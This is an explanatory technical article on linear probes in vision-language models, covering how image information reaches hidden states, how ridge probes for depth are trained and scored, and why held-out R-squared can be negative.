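# Linear probes for depth and other quantities in vision-language models, and what a negative R-squared means

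## Hidden states, probes and R-squared

A linear probe is a regression that predicts a quantity from the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers run the network on examples where they already know the true value, record the internal numbers, and fit a weighted sum of them to that value. A vision-language model is a network that takes a picture and a written prompt and produces text. In such a model, the value might be how far an object is from the camera or how deep the water is around a car. The usual score is R-squared, which equals 1 when every prediction is exact and 0 when the probe does only as well as always guessing the average value.

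A probe can score much higher or much lower than the model's own answers. Fuad, Qian and Zhu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 Vision, an open model from Meta, on estimating flood depth. With no training on the task, the model's answers reached an R-squared of 0.612. But linear probes on the same untuned model scored below zero at all eight layers the researchers examined, so guessing the average depth every time would have been more accurate.

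*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) found roughly the reverse in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. A probe recovered the depth of objects in computer-rendered scenes with an R-squared of 0.93, but the model judged only 61.8% of true-or-false statements about such scenes correctly, where chance is 50%. The contrast is a little weaker than it looks, because the statements cover five spatial relations, several of which need more than depth, and the same model was right 95.8% of the time when asked which of two marked objects in a photograph was closer. Still, a probe can recover depth accurately from a model that does poorly on questions requiring it.

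The two results are compatible, partly because vision-language models differ in where they store information about the image, and a probe reads from one place at a time.

### How a picture becomes hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters as a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, and passes through a stack of processing steps called layers. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write the update at each layer as

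h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where i is the token and l the layer. The term a is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and f is the contribution of a feed-forward network, which works on the token's own vector. Layers add to the hidden state and do not overwrite it. Something that an early layer put there can therefore survive to the end, though later additions may also cancel it.

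Vision-language models commonly have a vision encoder, a language model, and an adapter between them, as do the three models in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, a 2025 paper on chart reading. The encoder cuts the input picture into small square patches and computes a vector of features for each patch. The adapter converts those features to the vector length that the language model uses, and what happens next depends on the design.

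LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, converts a picture into tokens that its language model can process. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how a single trainable matrix W turns the encoder's features Z into image tokens H = WZ, each as long as a word's vector. The language model processes these tokens in the same sequence as the words of the prompt, and in the same way. Every image token therefore has its own hidden state at every layer, so a researcher can follow one patch of the picture through the layers. In models of this type, Neo and colleagues traced information about an object to a subset of the image tokens and found that some of it moves to the last token of the prompt in the middle to late layers.

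The Qwen-VL models also use this in-sequence design. Dan explains that each image token in Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a picture 768 pixels square becomes a 24 by 24 grid of 576 image tokens. The model also adds features from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model, so the language model receives visual information there as well as through its input vectors.

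Llama 3.2 Vision works differently. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's own account of the system, describe cross-attention layers inserted after every fourth ordinary layer of the language model. In an ordinary (self-attention) layer, tokens in the sequence exchange information with one another. In a cross-attention layer, each text token instead draws on the features of the picture. The model compares the text token's hidden state with every image feature, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum to the text token's hidden state. Leaving out some intermediate steps, for a text token t and image features p,

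new h(t) = h(t) + Σ weight(t, p) × value(p)

The Meta paper states that image tokens go only through the image encoder and the cross-attention layers. They skip the language model's ordinary layers, so an image patch has no hidden state there that changes from layer to layer. That paper describes a system still under development, but Hugging Face's *Mllama*, the software documentation for the released models, confirms that they use the same cross-attention adapter. It also notes one exception to the sequence holding only text, a placeholder token that marks where the image belongs in the prompt but does not represent any patch.

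Fuad and colleagues list the cross-attention layers in the 11-billion-parameter version as 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38 out of 40. The picture has not yet entered below layer 3, so if the prompt is always the same, the hidden states there are identical for every picture and a probe can only return a constant. From layer 3 upward, the hidden states depend on the picture, but only through those weighted sums.

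The sums are also quite selective. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* that each picture has between 1,601 and 6,404 image tokens, depending on resolution, and that the same small subset draws most of the weight, largely regardless of the text token or the layer. Discarding about 60% of the image features after the first cross-attention layer lowered the 11-billion-parameter model's score on SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, only from 72.6 to 71.4. This result may not carry over to depth, because the benchmarks consist of ordinary questions about pictures, and a model might need the discarded patches to tell 20 cm of water from 25 cm.

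Some spatial detail may be lost even earlier. Grattafiori and colleagues observed that encoders trained to match pictures with captions don't preserve fine-grained location information. To compensate, their model combines the encoder's final output with features from five of its intermediate layers, giving 7,680 numbers per patch.

### Where the probe reads

A probe needs a fixed-length vector for each example, so the researcher must choose which token or tokens to take it from. This location is called the reading position, and a report of a probe result is incomplete without it.

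When the sequence contains image tokens, a natural choice is to average the hidden states of the tokens that cover an object. Dan does this, using outlines from the rendering software. The probe then receives the object's exact location, which the model does not have. This averaging is not possible inside the language model of Llama 3.2 Vision, which has no patch-level hidden states. A probe there has to use the hidden states of text tokens, such as the object's name or the last token of the prompt, from which the model produces the first word of its answer.

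One can also average the hidden states over all input tokens, which is convenient when the sequence length varies. *From Behavioral Performance to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in its probing experiment. The paper presents VLM-Lens, a toolkit that extracts hidden states from any layer of 16 families of open vision-language models. Averaging can hide a local signal, however. If an object covers 10 of 576 image tokens, its tokens make up less than 2% of the average over the image, and including the text tokens lowers that share further.

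The order of the tokens also affects where a probe can succeed. In a standard language model, a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones, so when the picture comes before the question, the hidden states of the image tokens cannot depend on which object the question is about. In a scene with five objects, the image tokens may carry all five depths. The last token of the prompt, which comes after the question, may carry only the depth that the question requires, or perhaps just the finished answer. A probe for one object's depth could therefore succeed at the image tokens and fail at the last token in the same layer.

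### What a linear probe measures

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method to study the intermediate layers of image classifiers. At each layer they trained a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the picture's category from the features h at that layer. Only the probe's weights W and b changed during this training. The network itself stayed as it was, and they suggested thinking of probes as thermometers placed at many points in it. For a continuous quantity such as depth, the classifier becomes a linear regression:

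predicted depth = w · h + b

with one weight for each number in the hidden state.

In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio's probes were wrong on 99% of validation pictures when they read the raw pixels. The error fell almost steadily with depth in the network, to 31% at the last block, even though a layer cannot add information about the picture, since it computes its output from the previous layer's output. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality from information theory, which states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot contain more information about X than Y does. The pixels must therefore contain at least as much information about the category as any later layer.

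Only the form of the information improves. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the picture would help someone who needed to run from the lion. A linear probe therefore measures whether a very simple model can extract a quantity. Its score can be low even when the information is present in a tangled form, as it is in the pixels.

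Whether a quantity is "decodable" therefore depends on the kind of probe. Sheta and colleagues used a small neural network with 512 hidden units, which can pick up nonlinear patterns that a linear regression misses, so a quantity might be decodable in their sense but not in Alain and Bengio's.

### R-squared

For a continuous quantity, R-squared compares the probe's errors with those of a fixed baseline:

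R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the true value for an example, ŷ is the probe's prediction, and ȳ is the average of the true values over the examples being scored. The numerator is the sum of the probe's squared errors, and the denominator is the same sum for the mean predictor, which predicts ȳ for every example.

If the water in three pictures is 10, 20 and 30 cm deep, the mean predictor predicts 20 cm for each. It is off by 10, 0 and 10 cm, so its squared errors sum to 200.

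| True depth (cm) | Guesses A | Squared error | Guesses B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 19 | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| 30 | 29 | 1 | 40 | 100 |
| Sum | | 6 | | 300 |

Guesses A score 1 − 6/200 = 0.97, and guesses B score 1 − 300/200 = −0.5. Answering "20" all three times would score 0, which is higher than the score for guesses B.

Guesses B still put the three pictures in the right order with the right spacing, and subtracting 10 from each would make them perfect. A negative R-squared means that the predictions, as they stand, have a larger total squared error than the mean predictor, but they may be related to the true values.

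R-squared equals the square of a correlation when an ordinary least-squares regression with a constant term is scored on the same examples it was fitted to. It cannot be negative in that case, because the regression could always predict the average by setting its weights to zero. On held-out data, meaning examples not used in the fitting, a regression can do worse than predicting the average, so R-squared can be negative, and it has no lower limit. An R-squared of −0.3, typical of the flood-depth probes on the untuned model, means a squared error 30% larger than the mean predictor's, or a typical error about 14% larger. An R-squared of 0.93 means a squared error that is 7% of the mean predictor's.

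### Decodable, image-dependent, used

Three claims about depth need different evidence: that a probe can predict it from the model's hidden states, that the model perceives it, and that the model relies on it. A high probe score directly supports only the first.

A quantity is decodable if a specified kind of probe can predict it from hidden states on held-out data. A good R-squared by itself shows only that the quantity is decodable.

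A signal is image-dependent if it disappears when the researcher removes the picture or replaces it with another. A probe can also decode signals that are not image-dependent. Suppose the prompts ask about "the water around the bus" or "the water around the sedan", and the buses happen to stand in deeper water. A probe on the text tokens could then predict depth fairly well from the word "bus", and blanking out every picture would barely change its score. Even a signal that does come from the picture may reflect something that is only correlated with depth, such as the number of pixels an object covers.

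The model uses the information if altering it inside the model changes the answer in the predicted way. A researcher might add to the hidden states a vector that should correspond to 10 cm more water and check whether the model's estimate rises accordingly. A probe score can't replace this test, because a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use. Alain and Bengio trained probes on a small network for recognizing handwritten digits. Before the network was trained, when its weights were still random, a probe reading its layers could identify the digits with an error of 2%, compared with 8% without those layers. The information came from the image, but the network had not yet learned to turn it into an answer, so its own output would have been no better than chance.

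A model can also use information that a particular probe fails to decode. A language model chooses the next word by computing a score for every word in its vocabulary from the last layer's hidden state at the current token. If its answers follow the water level across a set of pictures, the hidden states behind those answers must also vary with the water level. A probe that has a negative R-squared on the same pictures may have used hidden states from other tokens or an earlier layer, or its training may have failed to find weights that work on new examples.

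## How a probe for a continuous quantity is trained

Once the hidden states are stored, training a probe is an ordinary regression problem. The data form a table with one row per example, a few thousand columns of hidden-state values, and one column of true depths. The regression is quick to solve, but the score depends on several training choices, and published protocols differ on most of them.

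### The target

The simplest target is metric depth, such as an object's distance from the camera in meters or the depth of water in centimeters. The probe minimizes squared error, so a 1 m error counts the same whether the object is 2 m or 50 m away. A 10% error therefore adds a hundred times as much to the loss at 20 m as at 2 m, and far objects tend to dominate the fit.

If a probe is trained to predict the logarithm of depth, the same percentage error counts equally at any distance. A 10% overestimate, for example, always adds about 0.095 to the logarithm. This suits a set of pictures that ranges from tabletops to streets. It suits floodwater depth less well, because zero has no logarithm and the step from 1 to 2 cm counts as much as the step from 50 cm to 1 m. R-squared values for depth and for its logarithm aren't comparable, even on the same pictures.

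A third option is relative depth. Dan centers depth within each scene, so the probe has to predict how much nearer or farther an object is than the scene's average. Suppose an indoor scene has objects at 1, 2 and 3 m and a street scene has objects at 11, 12 and 13 m. A probe that can only distinguish indoors from outdoors, and so predicts 2 m for every indoor object and 12 m for every outdoor one, gets an R-squared of 0.97 on metric depth. On centered depth, the same probe predicts zero for all six objects and gets an R-squared of 0.

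Depth order drops distances altogether. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, average the hidden states over each of two objects to get vectors c(A) and c(B), and train a logistic regression on the difference:

probability that A is closer = σ(w · (c(A) − c(B)) + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A linear depth probe implies a prediction of nearly the same form. Subtracting its estimates for the two objects leaves w · (c(A) − c(B)), and the constant cancels.

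Depth order is easier to predict than distance. Zou and Marttinen only include pairs of objects in photographs if their depths differ by at least 0.4 m and by a factor of at least 1.2, which excludes pairs at similar depths. The order can also be right when the distances are wrong. When Dan had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, draw top-down maps of medium-difficulty scenes, the objects were mostly in the right depth order (the median rank correlation was at least 0.94), but the maps kept only 61% of the true ratio of depth to width. A probe with high accuracy on depth order may therefore have a poor R-squared for depth in meters.

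Rendering software gives exact depth labels for the images it produces. For photographs, Zou and Marttinen label each object with the median depth-sensor reading inside its outline. In their experiments on changing the model's answers about photographs, they instead train the probe on estimates from Depth Anything 3, a network that predicts depth from images, and keep the sensor readings for evaluation. Errors in the labels limit how well any probe can score.

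### The reading position

Averaging over an object's image tokens requires a rule for patches that the object only partly covers. Dan weights each token by the object's mask:

c = Σ m(p) h(p) / Σ m(p)

where h(p) is the hidden state for patch p and m(p) is the share of the patch that the object covers. Zou and Marttinen instead take a plain average over the tokens whose patches are at least a quarter covered. If no patch qualifies, they take the one with the largest overlap.

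The rule matters most for small objects, which are often the distant ones. Zou and Marttinen accept rendered objects as small as 60 pixels, while one image token in Qwen3-VL covers 1,024 pixels. A 60-pixel object would fill about 6% of its patch, so the hidden state given to the probe would mostly represent the background.

Averaging text and image tokens together also requires a rule for weighting them. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) probed vision-language models for human ratings of how concrete a word is and how easily it brings a picture to mind. They averaged the text tokens and the image tokens separately, and for a combined version they took the mean of the two averages, so that text and image each contributed half regardless of how many tokens each had.

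Using the last token's hidden state avoids averaging, but that state depends on how the prompt ends, so the researcher has to keep the wording and formatting fixed.

A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on where in the model it is applied. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that generate a few vectors as intermediate steps before answering a multiple-choice question. They trained the same kind of probe to predict the answer letter at two positions. In their baseline version, the probe was right 69.1% of the time at the hidden state that produces the answer and 32.5% of the time at the last intermediate vector. Probing only the intermediate vectors might have suggested that the model encoded little information about the answer.

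### Splitting by scene

The researcher next sets aside the held-out data. All objects and frames from one scene should go on the same side of the split. Suppose the objects at 11 and 13 m in the street picture are in the training data and the one at 12 m is held out. A probe with thousands of weights can learn to recognize that street, for example from the color of the sky, and associate it with 12 m. It will then be right about the held-out object without measuring its depth, but the association is useless on a street it hasn't seen. The problem is worse with video, where neighboring frames are nearly identical, and with cropped or mirrored copies of a picture.

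In *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026) study a network that estimates which way surfaces face in photographs of rooms. Their probe predicts how large the finished network's error will be at each pixel. They train it on 83,712 pixels, 256 from each of 327 photographs, and keep all pixels from one photograph in the same part of the data. For judging how the probe will do on new rooms, the effective sample size is closer to 327 than to 83,712.

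Zou and Marttinen split the pairs at random, using 80% for training. This is harmless for their rendered scenes, which contain one pair each. But each photograph contributes up to three pairs, so pairs from the same room could end up in both the training and test sets. With so few pairs per photograph, any inflation of the test score is probably modest, but splitting by photograph would have avoided the problem.

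Confidence intervals should also account for the grouping of objects into scenes. Dan's 7,002 objects come from scenes of four to eight objects each, and he computes his intervals by resampling whole scenes. Resampling single objects would treat them as independent and usually make the intervals too narrow.

### Standardizing the features

Each column of the table is one dimension of the hidden state. Standardizing a column means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation:

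x = (h − μ) / s

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for training probes on text-only language models, computes μ and s from the training examples alone and applies them unchanged to all other examples. This is partly to prevent leakage, since held-out examples that help to set μ and s influence the probe they are supposed to test. The effect is often small, because μ and s contain no depths. It matters more when the held-out pictures come from a different source, such as another camera. Their hidden states may then have a different average, and subtracting that average would hide a shift that would be present when the probe is used in practice.

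Dividing by the standard deviation can cause problems when a column barely varies. Gao and colleagues replace a standard deviation of zero with 1, and Zou and Marttinen never divide by less than one millionth. Neither precaution helps with a column that is almost constant. If its standard deviation in training is 0.0001 and its value for a new picture is 0.01 away from the training average, the probe receives a value 100 standard deviations from that average.

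### Fitting the weights

Hidden states often have more dimensions than the researcher has examples. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the vectors that enter the language model of Qwen3.5-27B have 5,120 dimensions, and the original training folds for a counting task held 80 objects. A linear probe has one weight per dimension, so infinitely many sets of weights will normally reproduce the 80 training values exactly, and most of them do badly on new objects.

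Ridge regression chooses among them by adding a cost on large weights, the ridge penalty. It finds the w and b that minimize

Σ (y − b − w · x)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training examples and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀ(y − ȳ), b = ȳ

Here X is the table of standardized training features, y is the column of training depths, ȳ is their average and I is the identity matrix. When X has more columns than rows, XᵀX has no inverse, but adding λ to its diagonal gives it one. The weights also equal Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹(y − ȳ). For 80 objects, this form requires inverting an 80 by 80 matrix instead of a 5,120 by 5,120 one.

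The penalty does not include the constant b, so as λ grows, the weights shrink toward zero and the predictions move toward the average training depth. If the penalty included b, the predictions would move toward 0 cm.

Suppose the water is 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 cm deep in five pictures, and a single feature tracks the depth exactly. The average depth is 20 cm and the standard deviation is 7.07 cm, so the standardized feature runs from −1.41 to 1.41 and its squares sum to 5. With one feature, the solution reduces to

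w = Σ x(y − 20) / (Σ x² + λ) = 35.36 / (5 + λ)

| True depth (cm) | Feature x | Prediction, λ = 0 | Prediction, λ = 5 | Prediction, λ = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.41 | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| 15 | −0.71 | 15 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 25 | 0.71 | 25 | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| 30 | 1.41 | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| Weight (cm per standard deviation) | | 7.07 | 3.54 | 0.71 |
| R-squared on these five | | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

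A λ of 5 halves the weight, so the predictions span half the true range. At a λ of 45, the predictions all stay close to the average. In every column of the table, the feature contains the exact depth and the predictions are in the correct order, yet R-squared falls from 1 to 0.19 as λ increases. A low but positive R-squared can therefore come from a penalty too strong for the data. Any penalty worsens the fit in this example because the feature has no noise. With thousands of noisy features, some shrinkage usually improves predictions on new pictures.

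Without standardization, a ridge probe shrinks the effects of features with small standard deviations more than those of features with large ones. A probe trained on a single centered feature with standard deviation s and n examples keeps a fraction ns² / (ns² + λ) of the least-squares effect. With five examples and a λ of 5, it keeps half of the effect if the standard deviation is 1, 99.99% if it is 100, and 1% if it is 0.1.

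If a few dimensions of the hidden state take very large and variable values, the probe can use them with almost no penalty, whether or not they have anything to do with depth. Dimensions that track depth but vary only slightly are penalized so heavily that the probe barely uses them. Lowering λ enough to let the probe use them leaves the large dimensions with effectively no penalty. This is the other reason Gao and colleagues give for standardizing, since a few high-variance dimensions can otherwise dominate the choice of λ.

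Jiang and colleagues rescale each feature by its minimum and maximum instead. This also brings the features to a common range, but each feature's scale depends only on its two most extreme values. One outlier can squeeze the feature's other values together, and the penalty then falls harder on that feature.

A probe for depth order needs a penalty for another reason. If some set of weights sorts every training pair correctly, each doubling of those weights lowers the logistic loss further. Gao and colleagues point out that there may then be no finite best solution unless the researcher adds a penalty.

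### Choosing lambda

The researcher can't choose λ by minimizing the training error, since that error is always smallest with no penalty. The researcher needs examples that weren't used in the fit, and these have to come from the training data so that the held-out scenes aren't used to choose λ.

Chandrasekhar and Melnyk choose λ by five-fold cross-validation. They divide the training data into five parts, fit the probe on four, measure the error on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. They do this for ten values of λ, from 0.000001 to 1,000, and recompute the means and standard deviations for each fit from the four parts used. They then refit the probe with the selected λ on all the training data and score it once on the test images. Scoring several versions on the test images and reporting the best would mean using those images to choose the probe, as if they were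 training data.

Each layer's probe needs its own λ, because a penalty that suits one layer may not suit another. Reporting the highest of 30 layers' test scores overstates how well the probe performs. Gao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer with the best validation accuracy and then reporting that layer's test accuracy.

To measure how much tuning helps, they also trained probes for six yes-or-no properties of texts in six models, once with a fixed penalty and once with λ chosen on validation data. Tuning raised accuracy, averaged over layers, by 3.5 percentage points. The gain varied by property, from 0.1 to 7.7 points within one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

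On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, the fixed penalty reversed the ranking of the models. Accuracy fell from 68.7% to 67.7% to 66.3% as the Qwen models grew from 3 to 7 to 32 billion parameters. When the penalty was tuned, accuracy rose with model size, from 70.9% to 73.0% to 74.0%. This is probably because larger models have longer hidden states, which give an under-penalized probe more ways to fit noise. Accuracy in classification tasks like this one rarely falls far below chance, but R-squared has no lower bound, so an under-penalized depth probe can fail much more visibly.

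Tuning also made the probe's weights more stable. When Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a fifth of the training examples and refitted the probe, the median similarity between the resulting directions was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 without (1 would mean identical). Stability matters if the probe's direction will be added back into the model, a use in which a probe trained without a penalty can fail even if it predicts well.

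Zou and Marttinen use the same penalty λ for all models and layers, so no search can favor one layer over another. This did little visible harm in their rendered scenes, where the Qwen3-VL-8B probe was right more than 97% of the time at every layer above the input. For a harder target such as metric depth, it would be difficult to tell whether a probe did poorly at some layer because the signal was missing or because that layer needed a different λ.

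The effect of λ depends on the number of examples. In the five-picture example, a λ of 5 halved the weight. With 5,000 pictures spread over the same depths, it would lower the weight by 0.1%. If the loss sums the squared errors, as in the formula above, a λ of 1,000, the upper end of Chandrasekhar and Melnyk's grid, would shrink the weight of a lone standardized feature by about 1% with their 83,712 pixels and by 93% with 80 objects. Some protocols instead average the loss over examples, which makes the same λ a much stronger penalty. Gao and colleagues average, so when they refit on training and validation data together, they multiply λ by about 0.8, the training set's share of the combined data, to keep the penalty the same relative to the summed loss.

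If the search selects the largest λ on the list, the list probably should have included larger values. One remedy is to add a candidate that always predicts the average training depth, which is equivalent to an infinite λ. If no fitted probe beats that average in cross-validation, the procedure returns the average, and the held-out R-squared is near zero as long as the held-out scenes have a similar average depth. Without this candidate, the procedure returns a fitted probe even if every one predicts worse than the average.

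### How four protocols compare

| | Target | Hidden states | Scaling | Penalty | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and Marttinen | Which of two objects is closer | Difference between the objects' averaged image tokens | Mean and standard deviation of the training part | Fixed | Random, 80% for training |
| Chandrasekhar and Melnyk | Size of the finished network's error | Vector just before the output layer | Mean and standard deviation, recomputed in each fold | Ten values, five-fold cross-validation | Separate test images, with pixels from one image kept together |
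| Gao and colleagues | Yes-or-no property of a text | Last token | Mean and standard deviation of the training part | Chosen on validation data | 64% training, 16% validation, 20% test, repeated five times |
| Jiang and colleagues | Human rating of a word | Average of text tokens, image tokens or both | Minimum and maximum | Scikit-learn's ridge regression, value not given | Ten-fold cross-validation |

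The work of Jiang and colleagues is closest in subject to a metric depth probe, because they study a continuous quantity in vision-language models. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk use a more careful procedure, but their networks don't process language. Before computing their headline R-squared, they also sort the probe's predictions into 20 bins and replace each prediction with the average true value for its bin in the training data. This extra step can correct predictions that are too compressed, as in the λ = 45 column above, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those of a plain ridge probe.

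### What a paper has to report

A reader can interpret a probe's R-squared only if the paper gives

- the target, its unit, and the standard deviation of the held-out values;
- the layer, the tokens, the way of combining them, and the prompt;
- the length of the vectors and the number of examples and scenes in each part of the data;
- whether examples from one scene could fall on both sides of the split;
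- the scaling of the features and the data that determined it;
- the values of λ tried, the one selected at each layer, and whether the loss is a sum or an average;
- the R-squared on the training data as well as on the held-out data, with its variation across splits.

The typical error in centimeters is the standard deviation of the depths times √(1 − R²), so a reader who knows the standard deviation can calculate the error from R-squared. An R-squared of 0.93 means a typical error of about 2 cm if the standard deviation is 7 cm, and 13 cm if it is 50 cm. Two papers can therefore report very different scores for equally accurate probes. A probe that is typically off by 5 cm scores 0.5 on the five depths in the worked example and 0.94 on depths with a standard deviation of 20 cm.

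Comparing R-squared on the training and held-out data helps explain why a probe fails. If it is low on both, the regularization penalty may be too strong, or the features may have no linear relation to depth. If it is near 1 on the training data but low on held-out scenes, the probe has overfitted.

The number of examples limits what a low score can show. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* plots probe performance against the amount of training data. The curves show that low scores from the 80-object folds can't establish that the 5,120-dimensional vectors lack information about counts. A more flexible probe on the same vectors predicted the exact count 65.0% of the time.

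## Why R-squared falls below zero

Like ordinary least squares, ridge regression can't have a negative R-squared on its own training data, as long as the penalty leaves out the constant term. Always predicting the average training depth ȳ needs no weights and so incurs no penalty. The fitted probe minimizes the squared error plus the penalty, so its total can't be higher:

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖² ≤ Σ(y − ȳ)²

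The penalty term is never negative, so the probe's squared error is no larger than the mean predictor's, and R-squared is at least 0. This is true for every λ and any features, even random numbers.

A negative score on the training data points to a mistake in the fitting, most likely a missing constant. Standardized features average zero over the training examples, so without a constant the predictions also average zero, whatever the weights are. If the depths are 10, 20 and 30 cm, a probe that gets the differences between them exactly right but has no constant predicts −10, 0 and 10 cm. Each prediction is 20 cm too low, and R-squared is −5. If a heavy penalty also shrinks the weights to zero, the probe predicts 0 cm for every picture and scores −6. Penalizing the constant along with the weights has a similar but milder effect.

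The guarantee that R-squared won't be negative on the training data also requires the probe to minimize the same squared error that R-squared measures. A probe fitted to the logarithm of depth can have a negative R-squared when its predictions are converted back to centimeters, even on its training data.

On held-out data there is no such guarantee, and a negative score can arise in many ways.

### Correlation, spread and average error

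R-squared depends on how well the predictions correlate with the true depths, how widely they spread, and how far they are off on average. Let r be the correlation, s the standard deviation of the true depths, and a the standard deviation of the predictions divided by s. Let b be the average error, meaning the average prediction minus the average true depth (not the probe's constant term). The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around it:

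mean of (ŷ − y)² = b² + (as)² + s² − 2r(as)s

The mean predictor's mean squared error is s². Dividing by s² and subtracting the result from 1 gives

R² = 2ra − a² − (b/s)² = r² − (a − r)² − (b/s)²

The meteorologist Allan Murphy discussed this relation in a 1988 article on scoring weather forecasts. The climate forecasting software climpred still uses it to compute the same kind of score, *msess murphy*, from a correlation and two bias terms. That score ranges from minus infinity to 1.

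The last two terms can only lower the score, so R-squared never exceeds the squared correlation, and it equals the squared correlation only when b is zero and a equals r. When b is zero, a probe with a correlation of 0.4 does best if its predictions vary 40% as much as the true depths, which gives an R-squared of 0.16. If its predictions vary as much as the true depths, R-squared is 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20, even though the predictions contain information about depth. In general, when b is zero and r is positive, R-squared is negative whenever a is more than twice r.

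| Predictions | r | a | b/s | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40 for true depths of 10, 20, 30 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 | −0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 for true values of 1, 2, 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Perfect order and spacing, but a tenth of the true spread | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Weak signal, same spread as the truth | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Weak signal, 40% of the true spread | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 |

The second row comes from the documentation for *r2_score*, scikit-learn's Python function for computing R-squared. The documentation also notes that the score need not be the square of anything. The squared correlation for that row is 1. Squared correlation ignores errors in offset, scale and even sign, and it is never negative, so it can't show that a probe does worse than the mean predictor.

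Squared correlation and R-squared can disagree in sign even when both are close to zero. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk took fixed random projections of an image classifier's features and tested whether each projection could predict the classifier's loss on an image. For the fully trained classifier, the squared correlation averaged 0.0023. They also turned each projection into a predictor by dividing 5,000 calibration images into 20 bins and predicting the average loss in each bin. On the test images, these predictors had an average R-squared of −0.0002. Each bin's average, taken over 250 images, has a sampling variance of 1/250 of the loss variance, which would lower R-squared by about 0.004, enough to cancel a signal of this size.

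Explained variance, a third measure, helps separate the terms. It is one minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true values, which equals r² − (a − r)². According to scikit-learn, it equals R-squared when the errors average zero. R-squared is therefore lower than explained variance by (b/s)², the penalty for predictions that are too high or too low on average. Explained variance is lower than squared correlation by (a − r)², the penalty for predictions with the wrong spread. In the first row of the table, explained variance is 1 and R-squared is −0.5, so the error is entirely a constant offset.

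### Fitting noise

A probe trained on hidden states unrelated to depth can still partly fit the training depths. On new pictures, its predictions vary but have about zero correlation with the true depths, so R-squared is about −a², where a is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true depths.

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived how large this effect is for regression without a penalty. When there are more features than examples, they analyzed the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This minimum-norm fit is also what ridge regression approaches as λ goes to zero. They assumed features that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and let the number of examples n and the number of features p grow together. If the features contain no signal, their formulas imply a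 held-out R-squared of about

−p / (n − p) when p is less than n

−n / (p − n) when p is greater than n

For 384 training examples, this gives:

| Features | Expected held-out R-squared without any signal |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.03 |
| 100 | −0.35 |
| 350 | −10 |
| 400 | −24 |
| 768 | −1.0 |
| 4,096 | −0.10 |

The score is worst when there are about as many features as examples. The probe then has just enough weights to fit every training depth, including the noise, and those weights usually have to be very large. With 4,096 features, the minimum-norm fit uses many small weights instead, so its predictions on new pictures stay closer to the average.

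Adding features to an unpenalized probe can therefore raise its score from −24 to −0.10 although none of the features contain any information.

The same formulas show what happens to a real signal. Suppose a linear combination of the features accounts for a share q of the variance in depth, and the rest is noise. When p is greater than n, the minimum-norm fit is expected to score

R² = q × n/p − (1 − q) × n/(p − n)

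A probe fitted to 384 examples with 4,096 features has an R-squared of −0.005 when the signal accounts for half of the variance, and only 0.07 when it accounts for 90%. The fitted weights have to be a combination of the 384 training vectors, which span only 384 of the 4,096 dimensions, so the probe recovers about 9% of the signal. With 100 features instead, the R-squared would be 0.32 when the signal accounts for half of the variance.

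Hastie and colleagues also state that, in this setting, the minimum-norm fit never beats the mean predictor if the signal accounts for half of the variance or less, no matter how far the number of features exceeds the number of examples.

Hidden states don't match these assumptions exactly because their dimensions are correlated, which can help or harm the probe. If depth lies along the directions in which the hidden states vary most, the minimum-norm fit can work very well, and Hastie and colleagues give an example in which using no penalty is best. If depth isn't concentrated in those directions and most of the variation lies in a few hundred of them, a probe on 4,096 dimensions behaves more like one with a few hundred features. With 384 examples, that is close to the worst part of the table. Standardizing each dimension separately doesn't change this because it doesn't remove the correlations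 between dimensions.

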